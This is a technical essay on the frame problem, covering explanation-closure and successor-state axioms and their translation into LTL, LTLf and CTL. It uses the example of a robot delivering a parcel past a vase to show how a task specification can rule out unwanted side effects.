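# Explanation-closure and successor-state axioms as temporal-logic constraints on an agent's task

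## The frame problem and the logics used to state tasks

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave it its classic form in 1969 and, in doing so, encountered what they named the frame problem, which is that a formula describing what an action changes does not determine what stays the same. A later family of solutions uses explanation-closure axioms and successor-state axioms, which list, for each changeable fact, every action that can change it. Researchers devised these axioms to predict the state of the world after an action, but they can also be part of an agent's instructions. If the axioms are written in a temporal logic (a logic of what holds next, always or eventually) and joined to a goal by "and", the agent must reach the goal and leave everything else as it was.

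For example, a robot must deliver a parcel, and a vase stands in the corridor between the robot and the recipient. The robot can get the vase out of the way or take a longer route.

### Fluents, actions and situations

A fluent is a fact about the world whose truth can change from one step to the next. The example has three: Present (the vase is in its place), Waste (the vase carries a tag marking it as rubbish) and Delivered (the parcel has arrived). At the start, Present is true and the other two are false. A state assigns a truth value to every fluent, so three fluents give eight states, and each further fluent doubles the number. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, count 1,024 states for a system of ten light bulbs. Describing the flip of one switch state by state would be tedious, so action languages describe an action by its effect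 on individual fluents.

An action is an event that an agent triggers. The robot has five.

| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| tag | always | Waste becomes true |
| discard | always | Present becomes false, if Waste holds |
| shove | always | Present becomes false |
| pass | Present is false | Delivered becomes true |
| walk | always | one step of the detour; the fifth walk makes Delivered true |

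A full axiomatisation would add a counter for the robot's progress along the detour. Exactly one of these five actions occurs at each step, so no outside event, such as a cat or cleaner entering the corridor, can occur. The basic situation calculus has the same restriction. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list among its limitations that it cannot express simultaneous actions or hidden or unnamed events.

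*Reasoning about Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, 2024) presents Ray Reiter's version of the calculus, in which S0 is the initial situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For example, do(pass, do(shove, S0)) is the situation after a shove and then a pass. Each fluent takes a situation as its last argument, so Present(S0) means that the vase is in its place at the start. The predicate Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in s. For the corridor, Poss(pass, s) ≡ ¬Present(s).

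"Situation" has two senses in this literature. In the older sense, which Schubert (1990) keeps in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, a situation is a possible state of the universe. Reiter rejected that reading in a 1997 panel statement, which appears in Sandewall and Reiter's *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*. For Reiter, a situation is a finite sequence of actions: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." In the corridor, tagging the vase and then shoving it gives the same fluent values as shoving it and then tagging it, so the two orders lead to one situation in the older sense but two in Reiter's. Reiter's situations form a tree rooted at S0, with one successor per action, and whatever the robot actually does is one path through the tree.

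### What effect axioms leave open

An effect axiom records that a given action, under given conditions, makes a fluent true or false. Leaving walk aside, the example needs four, where s stands for any situation:

- Waste(do(tag, s))
- Waste(s) → ¬Present(do(discard, s))
- ¬Present(do(shove, s))
- Poss(pass, s) → Delivered(do(pass, s))

These four axioms suffice to prove that shove followed by pass delivers the parcel. After the shove the vase is not in its place, so pass is possible, and Delivered holds after it. Inserting an irrelevant action, as in shove, tag, pass, makes the proof fail at the second step. The axiom for tag establishes only Waste, so a world in which tagging an absent vase puts it back in the corridor satisfies all four axioms. The axioms also don't prove that the vase is still standing after the robot has merely tagged it.

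As Schubert retells it, McCarthy and Hayes ran into this gap when they wrote axioms for looking up a person's number and dialling it. They could not prove that the plan would work, because nothing in the axioms ruled out that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear. The course slides *The Situation Calculus and the Frame Problem* give an example in which block A stands on B, B stands on C, and a robot moves A onto D. The effect axioms entail that A is on D and that B is clear, but not that B is still on C, even though the robot moved only A.

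The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, each of which states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. For tag and Present there are two, one for each truth value:

- Present(s) → Present(do(tag, s))
- ¬Present(s) → ¬Present(do(tag, s))

The second of these axioms completes the proof for shove, tag, pass. But the designer must now write such axioms for nearly every pairing of an action with a fluent, and almost all of them state the obvious. Schubert adds that many are implausible once the world contains other agents. McCarthy and Hayes had to assume that the person being called would stay at home while the caller consulted the telephone book, but a real person might go out.

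Ideally, one could write a single general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this the common sense law of inertia and explains why it is hard to express in classical logic. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never cancel old conclusions, but a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions requires such cancelling. For example, moving an object normally leaves its colour unchanged, but not if it is moved into a pot of paint. Many researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. Schubert and Reiter stayed within classical logic and wrote the possible causes of change into the axioms. The article describes the technical problem as more or less solved. Philosophers have since used the name for a wider problem, still open,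 of how a mind can tell which of its beliefs an action bears on.

The frame problem is often discussed alongside two related problems. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe the ramification problem as its dual: how to avoid listing every indirect effect of an action, such as the water on the floor after someone shoves a vase of flowers. The qualification problem is that no list of an action's preconditions is ever complete. For example, a shove moves the vase unless someone has glued it down or filled it with lead.

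### Linear temporal logic

All of this concerns what one can prove about the world, whereas a task specifies which runs count as success. In planning by theorem proving, the method in the blocks-world slides, the planner proves that some reachable situation satisfies the goal and then extracts the plan from the proof. Such a goal constrains only the plan's final situation, but a temporal-logic formula can constrain the whole run.

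A run is a sequence of states, each of them a set of the propositions true at that moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to ordinary propositional logic:

- ○φ, "next": φ holds in the next state.
- ◇φ, "eventually": φ holds now or in some later state.
- □φ, "always": φ holds now and in every later state.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or in some later state, and φ holds in every state before that one.

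Propositions also represent actions. An action proposition is true in the state that the action has just produced, so ○shove means "the next action is shove". The run in which the robot shoves the vase and passes through is {Present}, {shove}, {pass, Delivered}. At its first state, ○shove and ◇Delivered are true and □Present is false.

Until is the operator that readers most often misremember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* illustrates it with "I will keep trying until I succeed", or try U succeed, which is false of someone who tries for ever and never succeeds. Philosophers usually read "later" strictly, while computer scientists let the present moment count, as the list above does. The formula Present U Delivered requires a delivery and requires the vase to stay in its place up to that point. The detour satisfies it and the shove does not. De Giacomo and Vardi,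 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the other two long-range operators from U: ◇φ abbreviates true U φ, and □φ abbreviates ¬◇¬φ. (Their informal gloss of U swaps its two arguments; their formal clause has them in the order given above.)

Computer scientists first proposed LTL for concurrent programs, whose runs never end. A delivery does end, so planners often want the finite version, LTLf. The syntax is identical, but some formulas change their meaning. Every state in an infinite run has a successor, but the last state of a finite run has none, so ○φ is false there for every φ, including "true". De Giacomo and Vardi use this to define a proposition Last as ¬○true, which holds exactly at the final state. Similarly, ¬○φ and ○¬φ are equivalent on infinite runs but differ at the end of a finite one, so a formula that puts ○ under □ needs care.

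Nested operators change meaning more drastically on finite runs. On an infinite run, □◇Present means that the vase is in its place infinitely often, and ◇□Present means that from some point on it never leaves. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite run both formulas mean only that the vase is in its place in the last state. A robot that knocks the vase over and stands it up again just before finishing would satisfy both.

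### Computation tree logic

An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so LTL can express only half of the precondition of pass. The formula □(○pass → ¬Present) states that if the robot passes next, the vase is gone now. LTL cannot express the other half, that if the vase is gone, the robot is able to pass, because, as De Giacomo and Vardi note, linear-time formalisms concern the runs that actually happen and not the ones that are merely possible.

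Computation tree logic (CTL) expresses possibility by putting a path quantifier before each temporal operator, either A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path" from the current state. The temporal operators are usually written as letters instead of symbols. The lecture notes *Temporal Logics* give X for ○, F for ◇ and G for □. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gloss AF φ as "φ is inevitable" and EF φ as "φ potentially holds". AG φ means that φ holds at every state on every path, and EG φ means that φ holds at every state on some path. AX φ means that φ holds at every immediate successor of the current state, and EX φ means that φ holds at some immediate successor.

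In the corridor's initial state, EF Delivered is true because several sequences of actions deliver the parcel, but AF Delivered is false because the robot could keep tagging the vase forever. The missing half of the precondition becomes AG(¬Present → EX pass). CTL can also express whether damage is reversible. AG EF Present means that from every state the robot can reach, some path leads to a state with the vase in its place. The formula is false here because none of the five actions puts the vase back.

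### Why "eventually Delivered" permits any side effect

The natural way to state the robot's task is ◇Delivered, the form that De Giacomo and Vardi give to a planning goal. At least three courses of action satisfy it:

| Actions | Steps | Vase in place at the end | Vase tagged as rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| shove, pass | 2 | no | no |
| tag, discard, pass | 3 | no | yes |
| walk, five times | 5 | yes | no |

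A planner that prefers short plans will choose the shove, with no fault in its reasoning. The truth of a formula on a run depends only on the propositions that occur in the formula, and the only one in ◇Delivered is Delivered. So if a run satisfies the goal, it will still do so after any change to the values of Present and Waste at any of its states, although the laws of the corridor may forbid some of the resulting runs. The same holds for any other fluent one might add, such as one describing the carpet or the neighbour's bicycle.

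Solving the frame problem for the robot's model of the world does not help with this. Frame axioms, or any better substitute, let the robot work out exactly what a shove changes and what it leaves alone. The robot can then still prove that the plan "shove, pass" succeeds, because the gap is in the instruction.

A designer could patch the instruction by hand to ◇Delivered ∧ □Present, which rules out the shove and the discard and leaves the detour. This still allows the robot to tag the vase as rubbish on its way round, so the designer adds □¬Waste, and then another conjunct for each thing in the building that the robot might disturb. These conjuncts are also too strong, because they fix a value where the designer only wanted to prevent a change. If someone took the vase home yesterday, □Present is false before the robot moves, so the task is impossible. □Present also forbids removing the vase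 once it is tagged as rubbish, even if the household wants tagged rubbish cleared away.

The designer wants each fluent to keep its value unless an action with an accepted reason changes it. In ordinary speech, the designer can express this by adding a short clause to the request, as in "deliver the parcel, and leave everything else alone." The problem is to find a formula that means the same as that clause.

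## Deriving the axioms from a list of effects

Effect axioms state what each action changes, but to specify that everything else stays the same, the designer needs that information organized by fluent. Reiter (1991) gave a mechanical procedure for reorganizing it in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*. Soutchanski (2025) works through the procedure in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, a set of lecture notes that includes some of Reiter's slides.

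### The procedure

The procedure takes one fluent at a time and begins by collecting its effect axioms. Present has two:

- Waste(s) → ¬Present(do(discard, s))
- ¬Present(do(shove, s))

Next, a variable a replaces the named action, and the name moves into the condition. "After a shove the vase is gone" is logically equivalent to "after any action a, if a is a shove, the vase is gone", so nothing changes except the form:

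- (a = discard ∧ Waste(s)) → ¬Present(do(a, s))
- a = shove → ¬Present(do(a, s))

Two implications with the same conclusion are equivalent to a single implication from "one condition or the other", so these merge:

- ((a = discard ∧ Waste(s)) ∨ a = shove) → ¬Present(do(a, s))

The left-hand side is the condition γ− for Present. In general, γ− covers every way that doing action a in s makes the fluent false, and γ+ covers every way that it makes the fluent true. None of the robot's actions puts the vase back, so γ+ for Present is "false". For Waste, γ+ is a = tag and γ− is "false".

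When actions take arguments, the conditions need quantifiers. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018) uses a world in which an object x breaks if a robot drops it while it is fragile, or if a bomb explodes next to it. Then γ+ for Broken(x) is ∃r(a = drop(r, x) ∧ Fragile(x, s)) ∨ ∃b(a = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, x, s)). A robot can also repair x, so γ− is ∃r(a = repair(r, x)).

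Up to this point every line follows from the designer's effect axioms. The next step adds something new, the assumption that the effect axioms for a fluent cover every way in which an action can change it. No set of effect axioms entails this, which is why the proof for shove, tag, pass failed earlier. The designer has to write the completeness assumption down as extra premises, and these are the two explanation-closure axioms:

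- F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ−
- ¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ+

For Present they become:

- Present(s) ∧ ¬Present(do(a, s)) → (a = discard ∧ Waste(s)) ∨ a = shove
- ¬Present(s) → ¬Present(do(a, s))

So if the vase has just left its place, the robot either shoved it or discarded it while it carried the tag, and a missing vase never comes back. Substituting tag for a in the last formula gives the frame axiom that the failed proof needed. Closure axioms are frame axioms in another form, because the general axiom for losing F is equivalent to F(s) ∧ ¬γ− → F(do(a, s)). Since a ranges over all actions, one such axiom replaces a separate frame axiom for every action that does not change the fluent.

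The last step combines the effect axioms and the closure axioms into a single biconditional, the successor-state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ+ ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ−)

F holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it already held and the action did not make it false. For the corridor, the procedure gives the following, where Steps(s) is the number of detour steps the robot has taken by s.

| Fluent | γ+ | γ− | Successor-state axiom |
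|---|---|---|---|
| Present | false | (a = discard ∧ Waste(s)) ∨ a = shove | Present(do(a, s)) ≡ Present(s) ∧ ¬((a = discard ∧ Waste(s)) ∨ a = shove) |
| Waste | a = tag | false | Waste(do(a, s)) ≡ a = tag ∨ Waste(s) |
| Delivered | a = pass ∨ (a = walk ∧ Steps(s) = 4) | false | Delivered(do(a, s)) ≡ a = pass ∨ (a = walk ∧ Steps(s) = 4) ∨ Delivered(s) |

The value of Steps is a number, so Steps has no γ+ and γ−. It still has a successor-state axiom, which sets Steps(do(a, s)) to Steps(s) + 1 if a is walk, and to Steps(s) otherwise. Bacchus and colleagues write the same kind of axiom for the position of a robot that moves along a line.

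The finished axioms are worth checking for unintended decisions. For example, under the axiom for Waste, a tag never comes off, even after the robot has discarded the vase. A designer who wants the tag to come off must add an effect axiom.

### Two side conditions and the proof

The procedure assumes unique names for actions, so different action names stand for different actions. If actions take arguments, equal actions must also have equal arguments. To prove that the vase survives being tagged, we substitute tag for a in the axiom for Present, and then need tag ≠ shove and tag ≠ discard. These inequalities must be assumed, because "tag" and "shove" could logically be two names for one action. The corridor's five actions need ten such inequalities.

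The procedure also requires that γ+ and γ− never both hold. Present and Waste meet this requirement trivially, because one of their two conditions is always "false". If the robot had a sixth action, replace, that put the vase back, unique names would make it distinct from shove and discard, so the two conditions for Present still could not both hold. If the same action appears in both conditions, the state must determine which one can hold. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, toggling a switch turns it up if it was down and down if it was up. If Up(s) means that the switch is up in state s, γ+ is a = toggle ∧ ¬Up(s) and γ− is a = toggle ∧ Up(s), which cannot both be true.

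Under these conditions, the effect and closure axioms together are equivalent to the successor-state axiom. Soutchanski proves this by a chain of rewritings, but an argument by cases is easier to follow. Below, F stands for F(s) and F′ for F(do(a, s)).

Assume the effect and closure axioms. If γ+ holds, its effect axiom gives F′. If F holds and γ− does not, closure gives F′, because F can become false only when γ− holds. Conversely, suppose F′ holds. Then γ− is false, since otherwise its effect axiom would give ¬F′. If F was already true, then F ∧ ¬γ− holds. If F was false, closure gives γ+. Hence F′ ≡ γ+ ∨ (F ∧ ¬γ−).

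Conversely, the successor-state axiom immediately implies γ+ → F′. It also implies both closure axioms. If F is true and F′ is false, then F ∧ ¬γ− must be false, so γ− is true. If F is false and F′ is true, then γ+ must be true. Deriving γ− → ¬F′ also requires the consistency condition, because γ− makes F ∧ ¬γ− false, but F′ is false only if γ+ is false too. If γ+ and γ− are both true, the effect axioms contradict each other, while the successor-state axiom makes F′ true. A designer who writes successor-state axioms directly can therefore miss a mistake that would have caused a contradiction between separate effect axioms.

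The biconditional also works as a rewriting rule, in a procedure Reiter calls regression. To find out whether the vase is in place after tag and then discard, we replace Present(do(discard, do(tag, S0))) with the right-hand side of its axiom. With unique names, this simplifies to Present(do(tag, S0)) ∧ ¬Waste(do(tag, S0)). The axiom for Waste turns Waste(do(tag, S0)) into tag = tag ∨ Waste(S0), which is true, so the vase is gone. Each round of rewriting removes one "do", until only facts about S0 remain.

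### Actions that are impossible

In Reiter's 1991 version of the axiom, the condition "Poss(a, s) →" preceded the whole biconditional. He dropped this condition in his 2001 book *Knowledge in Action*, and the formulas above also omit it. Vaezian (2019) compares the two versions in *On the Role of Possibility in Action Execution and Knowledge*.

The two axioms differ when the robot tries to pass while the vase is still standing. The 1991 axiom leaves Delivered(do(pass, S0)) undetermined. The 2001 axiom makes it true, because pass is in γ+ whether or not it is possible. Reiter calls do(pass, S0) a ghost situation and excludes it with a separate definition of which action sequences are executable. Vaezian prefers a stronger reading of completeness, in which a fluent changes only if the action was possible, so Delivered stays false.

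A task specification that uses the 2001 form also has to state the preconditions. Without them, the shortest plan that satisfies the specification is for the robot to pass through the vase.

### Where the parts came from

Researchers were listing the causes of a change before Reiter had a procedure for deriving the list. In 1987 Haas, in *The Case for Domain-Specific Frame Axioms*, proposed such axioms for a world with one robot that does one thing at a time. Schubert reproduces an example: if the robot was holding an object and no longer is, its action was to put that object down. Schubert allowed dropping as an alternative and named these formulas explanation-closure axioms, because each gives a complete set of explanations for a type of change. (They also appear as "cause-closure axioms" in *The Myth of Domain-Independent Persistence*.)

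Schubert insists that explanation-closure axioms differ from the frame axioms of McCarthy and Hayes. A traditional frame axiom lets us infer that a robot still holds an object from the fact that the robot walked. A closure axiom lets us infer it from the fact that the robot neither put the object down nor dropped it. If the robot can drop things while walking, the frame axiom is false but the closure axiom is still true.

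*Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert, 1994) tested the idea on a dozen or so problems that Erik Sandewall had assembled as a challenge for non-monotonic logics of action. One was the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at a turkey. Logics that minimise abnormal changes have trouble with this problem. As Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues explain, they admit a second story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the turkey survives, because neither story's abnormal changes are a subset of the other's.

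Schubert's solution needs no minimising. One closure axiom states that a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if someone fires it, unloads it or spins its chamber. The agent, Joe, loads the gun between times 4 and 6, fires it between times 10 and 12, and does nothing else. So the gun is still loaded at time 10, and the turkey is dead at time 12. That Joe does nothing else is a separate premise, which Schubert calls action closure. The situation calculus has this premise built in, because a situation is the full sequence of actions. Classical reasoning of this kind solved all the test problems except one variant of the "potato in the tailpipe" problem, for which Schubert suggests using probabilities.

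Haas and Schubert wrote their closure axioms by hand. Pednault (1989), in *ADL*, showed how to generate frame axioms systematically from effect axioms, though still separately for each action. Reiter combined the two approaches, so that the effect axioms determine the closure axioms and the variable a keeps them short. Bacchus and colleagues credit Haas, Schubert and Pednault, and Vaezian also credits Ernest Davis. Three successor-state axioms replace the thirty frame axioms that the corridor's three original fluents and five actions would need by the usual worst-case count of two for each pairing of an action with a fluent.

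Schubert welcomed the derivation but kept effect axioms and closure axioms separate, because the completeness assumption fails even in some simple worlds. For example, a robot that goes to an object ends up next to it, but may also end up next to other things nearby, depending on its exact path. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the robot comes to be next to an object only by going to that object. One can still state that if the robot has come to be next to x, it went either to x or to something near x. This necessary condition differs from the sufficient one, going to x, so no biconditional can express both.

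### Why Reiter wrote "sometimes"

The subtitle of Reiter's paper includes the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)". According to Soutchanski, "sometimes" means that the solution is restricted to simple actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and take no time, in a world without constraints between fluents. For the corridor, the troublesome restrictions are that actions must have definite outcomes and that there can be no constraints between fluents.

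Suppose the robot could also nudge the vase, which sometimes knocks it over and sometimes does not. The present state does not determine the outcome, so nudge has no effect axiom of the required form and γ− cannot include it correctly. The successor-state axiom implies that the vase always survives a nudge if the designer leaves nudge out of γ−, and that it always falls if the designer includes it. Explanation closure alone can still handle this case, because the designer can add nudge to the actions that might account for a missing vase.

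Bacchus and colleagues keep the biconditional by splitting the action into deterministic ones. In their model, a robot that tries to move a distance x actually performs advance(x, y), where y is the distance it covers. The robot chooses x but does not directly control y. Each advance(x, y) is deterministic, so Reiter's procedure applies to it unchanged. In the corridor, "nudge" would be split into nudge-and-topple and nudge-and-miss. The robot could not choose between them, and γ− would list only nudge-and-topple.

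Constraints between fluents cause a more serious problem. Suppose we add a fluent Clear, meaning that the corridor is clear, and the state constraint Clear(s) ≡ ¬Present(s). No effect axiom mentions Clear, so the procedure finds γ+ and γ− both empty and produces Clear(do(a, s)) ≡ Clear(s), which means that no action ever clears the corridor. But a shove removes the vase, so by the constraint it also clears the corridor. The axioms now contradict each other, so anything follows from them. The completeness assumption is false here because the list of effects omits the shove's indirect effect on Clear. Bacchus and colleagues exclude state constraints from their theory because such constraints can implicitly contain effect axioms.

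### Compiling indirect effects

The designer could work out the indirect effects by hand and add them to the list. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, automates this for a common class of constraints. The running example is the water supply of a power plant. A power supply runs a pump that fills a container called the header, which supplies a boiler. Operators can also fill the header manually. One constraint is that water is entering the header if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on.

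Now someone switches on the pump. The constraint requires something else to change but does not determine what. Water could start to enter the header, the power supply could fail, or the pump could break. Each outcome satisfies the constraint with one further change, so minimizing change does not single one out. McIlraith reads the implication as causal, running from left to right only. The engineer wrote "water is entering" on the right-hand side, so that is the fluent that changes.

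With the direction fixed, Reiter's procedure needs only a small extension. The left-hand sides of the constraints join γ+ and γ−, evaluated in the situation after the action. McIlraith then makes the completeness assumption for direct and indirect causes together, writes the closure axioms and combines everything as before. If a prime marks a fluent's value after the action, the result for the header is:

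Water′ ≡ Manual′ ∨ (PowerOK′ ∧ PumpOK′ ∧ PumpOn′) ∨ (Water ∧ a ≠ stop-siphon)

Once water flows, a siphon keeps it flowing until someone stops the siphon. The right-hand side still refers to the situation after the action, so the last step removes the primes by regression. For example, PumpOn′ becomes a = turn-on-pump ∨ (PumpOn ∧ a ≠ turn-off-pump). The finished axiom contains ten actions. One is repairing a failed power supply, which starts the water if the pump is already switched on. A person listing the causes of water in the header could easily have forgotten it.

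The same treatment removes the contradiction in the corridor. Split the constraint into ¬Present → Clear and Present → ¬Clear, both read from left to right, and the compiled axiom is:

Clear(do(a, s)) ≡ ¬Present(s) ∨ a = shove ∨ (a = discard ∧ Waste(s))

McIlraith's title keeps the word "sometimes" from Reiter's, and the method does have limits. The fluents must form layers, each depending only on the layers below, so the method does not cover systems with feedback loops. The compiled axioms can become very long, in which case McIlraith suggests stopping one step early and keeping the version with primes. The consistency condition also becomes harder to check. For example, stopping the siphon while a working pump is running satisfies both the conditions for water to enter and the conditions for it not to enter, so the theory has to make that action impossible in that situation.

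*Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin 2011) describes an implemented compiler that also starts from causal rules, such as "if a package is in a truck and the truck is at a location, the package is at that location". If the rules leave an action's effect on a fluent indeterminate, the program outputs two implications instead of a biconditional, which is close to the separation Schubert recommended. One implication gives the strongest condition that must have held if the fluent is true afterwards, and the other gives the weakest condition that guarantees it.

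Compilation still requires the completeness assumption, which must now cover indirect causes as well. McIlraith defends the assumption for industrial equipment, where the number of components is fixed and the environment is controlled, but concedes that it may not hold in every domain.

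## Translating the axioms into LTL, LTLf and CTL

A successor-state axiom ranges over all actions and all situations, but LTL has no variables for either, so the translation needs a fixed, finite vocabulary. The designer chooses the objects that matter and introduces one proposition for each ground fluent and ground action, where "ground" means applied to particular objects. For two robots and three breakable objects, Broken(x) becomes three propositions and drop(r, x) becomes six. The corridor has one robot and one vase, so its three fluents and five actions can serve as propositions unchanged. Steps is a number, so it needs one proposition per value. Six are enough, one for each value from zero to four and one for five or more.

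### From situations to states

Most of the translation is substitution:

| Situation calculus | LTL |
|---|---|
| Present(s) | Present |
| Present(do(a, s)) | ○Present |
| a = shove | ○shove |
| for every a and s | □ |

The last row loses something, because "for every s" covers the whole tree of situations, whereas □ covers only the states of one run.

In the situation calculus, do(a, s) contains exactly one action. In LTL, nothing prevents two action propositions from being true in the same state, or none. Calvanese, De Giacomo and Vardi (2002), in *Reasoning about Actions and Planning in LTL Action Theories*, therefore add two conjuncts:

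- □(start ∨ tag ∨ discard ∨ shove ∨ pass ∨ walk)
- □(¬(tag ∧ discard) ∧ ¬(tag ∧ shove) ∧ …), with one term for each pair of actions

The pairs serve the same purpose as Reiter's inequalities, such as tag ≠ shove. The extra action, start, is a dummy that has no effects and holds in the first state, which no real action produced. De Giacomo and Vardi's encoding has no dummy, so its first state carries an arbitrary action label that has no consequences. The specification also needs the initial state, start ∧ Present ∧ ¬Waste ∧ ¬Delivered, and the precondition □(○pass → ¬Present).

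Authors differ on where an action proposition belongs. Calvanese and colleagues make it true in the state that the action has just produced. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, make it true in the state that the action leaves, so every state has an action except the last. Here is the run "tag, discard, pass" under both conventions:

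| State | True fluents | Action just performed | Action about to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present | start | tag |
| 1 | Present, Waste | tag | discard |
| 2 | Waste | discard | pass |
| 3 | Waste, Delivered | pass | none |

Replacing ○tag with tag, and doing the same for every other action, converts a formula from the first convention to the second. Copying a formula unchanged from one paper into a specification that follows the other shifts every action by one step. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, records cases where people attached a term under "next" to the wrong state even without switching conventions. The formulas below follow Calvanese and colleagues unless stated otherwise.

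### Three published forms

Calvanese and colleagues write one formula per fluent:

□(○F ≡ ⋁a(φ+a ∧ ○a) ∨ (F ∧ ⋀b(¬φ−b ∨ ○¬b)))

Here a runs through the actions that can make F true, and φ+a is the condition under which a does so. Likewise, b runs through the actions that can make F false, under the condition φ−b. This is Reiter's axiom with γ+ and γ− written out action by action. With the conditions derived earlier, the formula for Present is:

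□(○Present ≡ Present ∧ (¬Waste ∨ ○¬discard) ∧ ○¬shove)

In state 0 of the run above, the vase is in its place and untagged, and the next action is neither a discard nor a shove, so the right-hand side is true. Present holds in state 1. In state 1, Waste is true and the next action is discard, so the right-hand side is false, and Present is false in state 2. From then on, both sides are false.

De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 version has one formula for each pairing of an action A with a fluent F:

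□(○A → (○F ≡ φ+ ∨ (F ∧ ¬φ−)))

The conditions φ+ and φ− are what remains of γ+ and γ− after substituting A for the variable a. Present needs five formulas:

- □(○tag → (○Present ≡ Present)), and the same for pass and walk
- □(○discard → (○Present ≡ Present ∧ ¬Waste))
- □(○shove → (○Present ≡ false))

On the same run, the formula for tag applies in state 0 and requires the vase to stay in its place. The formula for discard applies in state 1, where Present ∧ ¬Waste is false, so the vase must be gone in state 2. The formula for pass applies in state 2 and requires the vase to stay gone.

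The same paper also encodes classical frame axioms. It does so for STRIPS, a planning language in which each action has a precondition, a list of fluents it adds and a list of fluents it deletes. For each action A there is one formula for everything on neither list:

□(○A → ⋀(F ≡ ○F)), where F runs through the fluents that A neither adds nor deletes

Separate formulas cover preconditions and effects. Adding the initial state, the one-action conjuncts and the goal gives a formula that some finite run satisfies exactly when a plan exists, and that run contains the plan. Ignoring the step counter, the frame formula for tag, which adds only Waste, is □(○tag → (Present ≡ ○Present) ∧ (Delivered ≡ ○Delivered)). A STRIPS action always has the same effects, so the designer has to split discard into discard-tagged, which requires Waste and deletes Present, and discard-untagged, which requires ¬Waste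 and deletes nothing. Then the run above passes again. The frame formula for tag preserves Present in state 0, discard-tagged deletes it in state 1, and the frame formula for pass keeps it false in state 2.

The three forms agree when the specification is correct but differ when the designer omits something. Suppose the designer omits the conjunct requiring at least one action per step, and the vase vanishes in a step with no action. The per-fluent formula rules this out because no listed action explains the change. The per-action and frame formulas permit it because each applies only if its action occurs. For the same reason, an action missing from the per-fluent formula cannot change the vase, but an action without its own per-action formula can change it in any way. This applies to start as well, unless the designer confines start to the first state.

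Explanation closure can also stand alone, without the effect axioms:

□(Present ∧ ○¬Present → (Waste ∧ ○discard) ∨ ○shove)

Every possible run in the corridor satisfies this formula, including the one with the shove. If the designer strikes shove from the list, the result is an inertia conjunct with a single exception:

□(Present ∧ ○¬Present → Waste ∧ ○discard)

The shove now violates the formula, while the detour and the run "tag, discard, pass" satisfy it. (Whether such a formula binds the robot or misdescribes the corridor depends on its place in the specification.)

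LTL can also express effects that fit no successor-state axiom. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of a tree that eventually falls if someone keeps chopping: ◇□¬chop ∨ ◇falls-down. A designer could use the same form to state that the robot's nudge, whose effect is uncertain, eventually topples the vase if repeated endlessly. But the formula only works on infinite runs, because on a finite run ◇□¬chop means only that the last action was not a chop.

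### The last state of a finite run

The per-fluent form was designed for infinite runs, and a designer who pastes it into LTLf can make a simple task impossible. The formula for Delivered is:

□(○Delivered ≡ ○pass ∨ (Four ∧ ○walk) ∨ Delivered)

where Four means that the robot has taken four steps of the detour. In state 3 of the run above, Delivered is true, so the right-hand side is true. State 3 has no successor, so ○Delivered is false and the run violates the formula. Every other successful run fails in the same way, because Delivered never becomes false again once it is true. No finite run satisfies both this formula and ◇Delivered.

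In general, every term that begins with ○ is false in the last state, so the per-fluent form reduces to ¬(F ∧ ⋀b¬φ−b). F must therefore be false at the end unless the condition for some deleting action holds. For Present, the condition for shove is simply "true", so that formula escapes by luck. If the designer strikes shove from it, the luck runs out:

□(○Present ≡ Present ∧ (¬Waste ∨ ○¬discard))

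At the end of a finite run, the vase must now be gone or tagged as rubbish. Taking the detour satisfies the formula if the robot also tags the vase at some point, but not otherwise, so a conjunct meant to protect the vase gives the robot a reason to mark it for disposal.

Moving a negation has a similar effect, because in the last state ○¬Present is false and ¬○Present is true. The inertia conjunct above uses ○¬Present, so it imposes no constraint in the last state. If the designer writes it with ¬○Present, a vase that is still standing at the end counts as having just disappeared without an accepted cause. A run that makes a delivery then satisfies the conjunct only if the robot tags and discards the vase.

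De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, found the same mistake in DECLARE, a language for specifying business processes. One of its standard patterns is supposed to prevent task b from coming directly after task a, but the published formula used ○¬b, which also prevents a from being the last task. None of the informal descriptions of the pattern mentioned this restriction.

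One repair is to put a guard in front of the biconditional, so that it applies only if there is a next state:

□(○true → (○Delivered ≡ ○pass ∨ (Four ∧ ○walk) ∨ Delivered))

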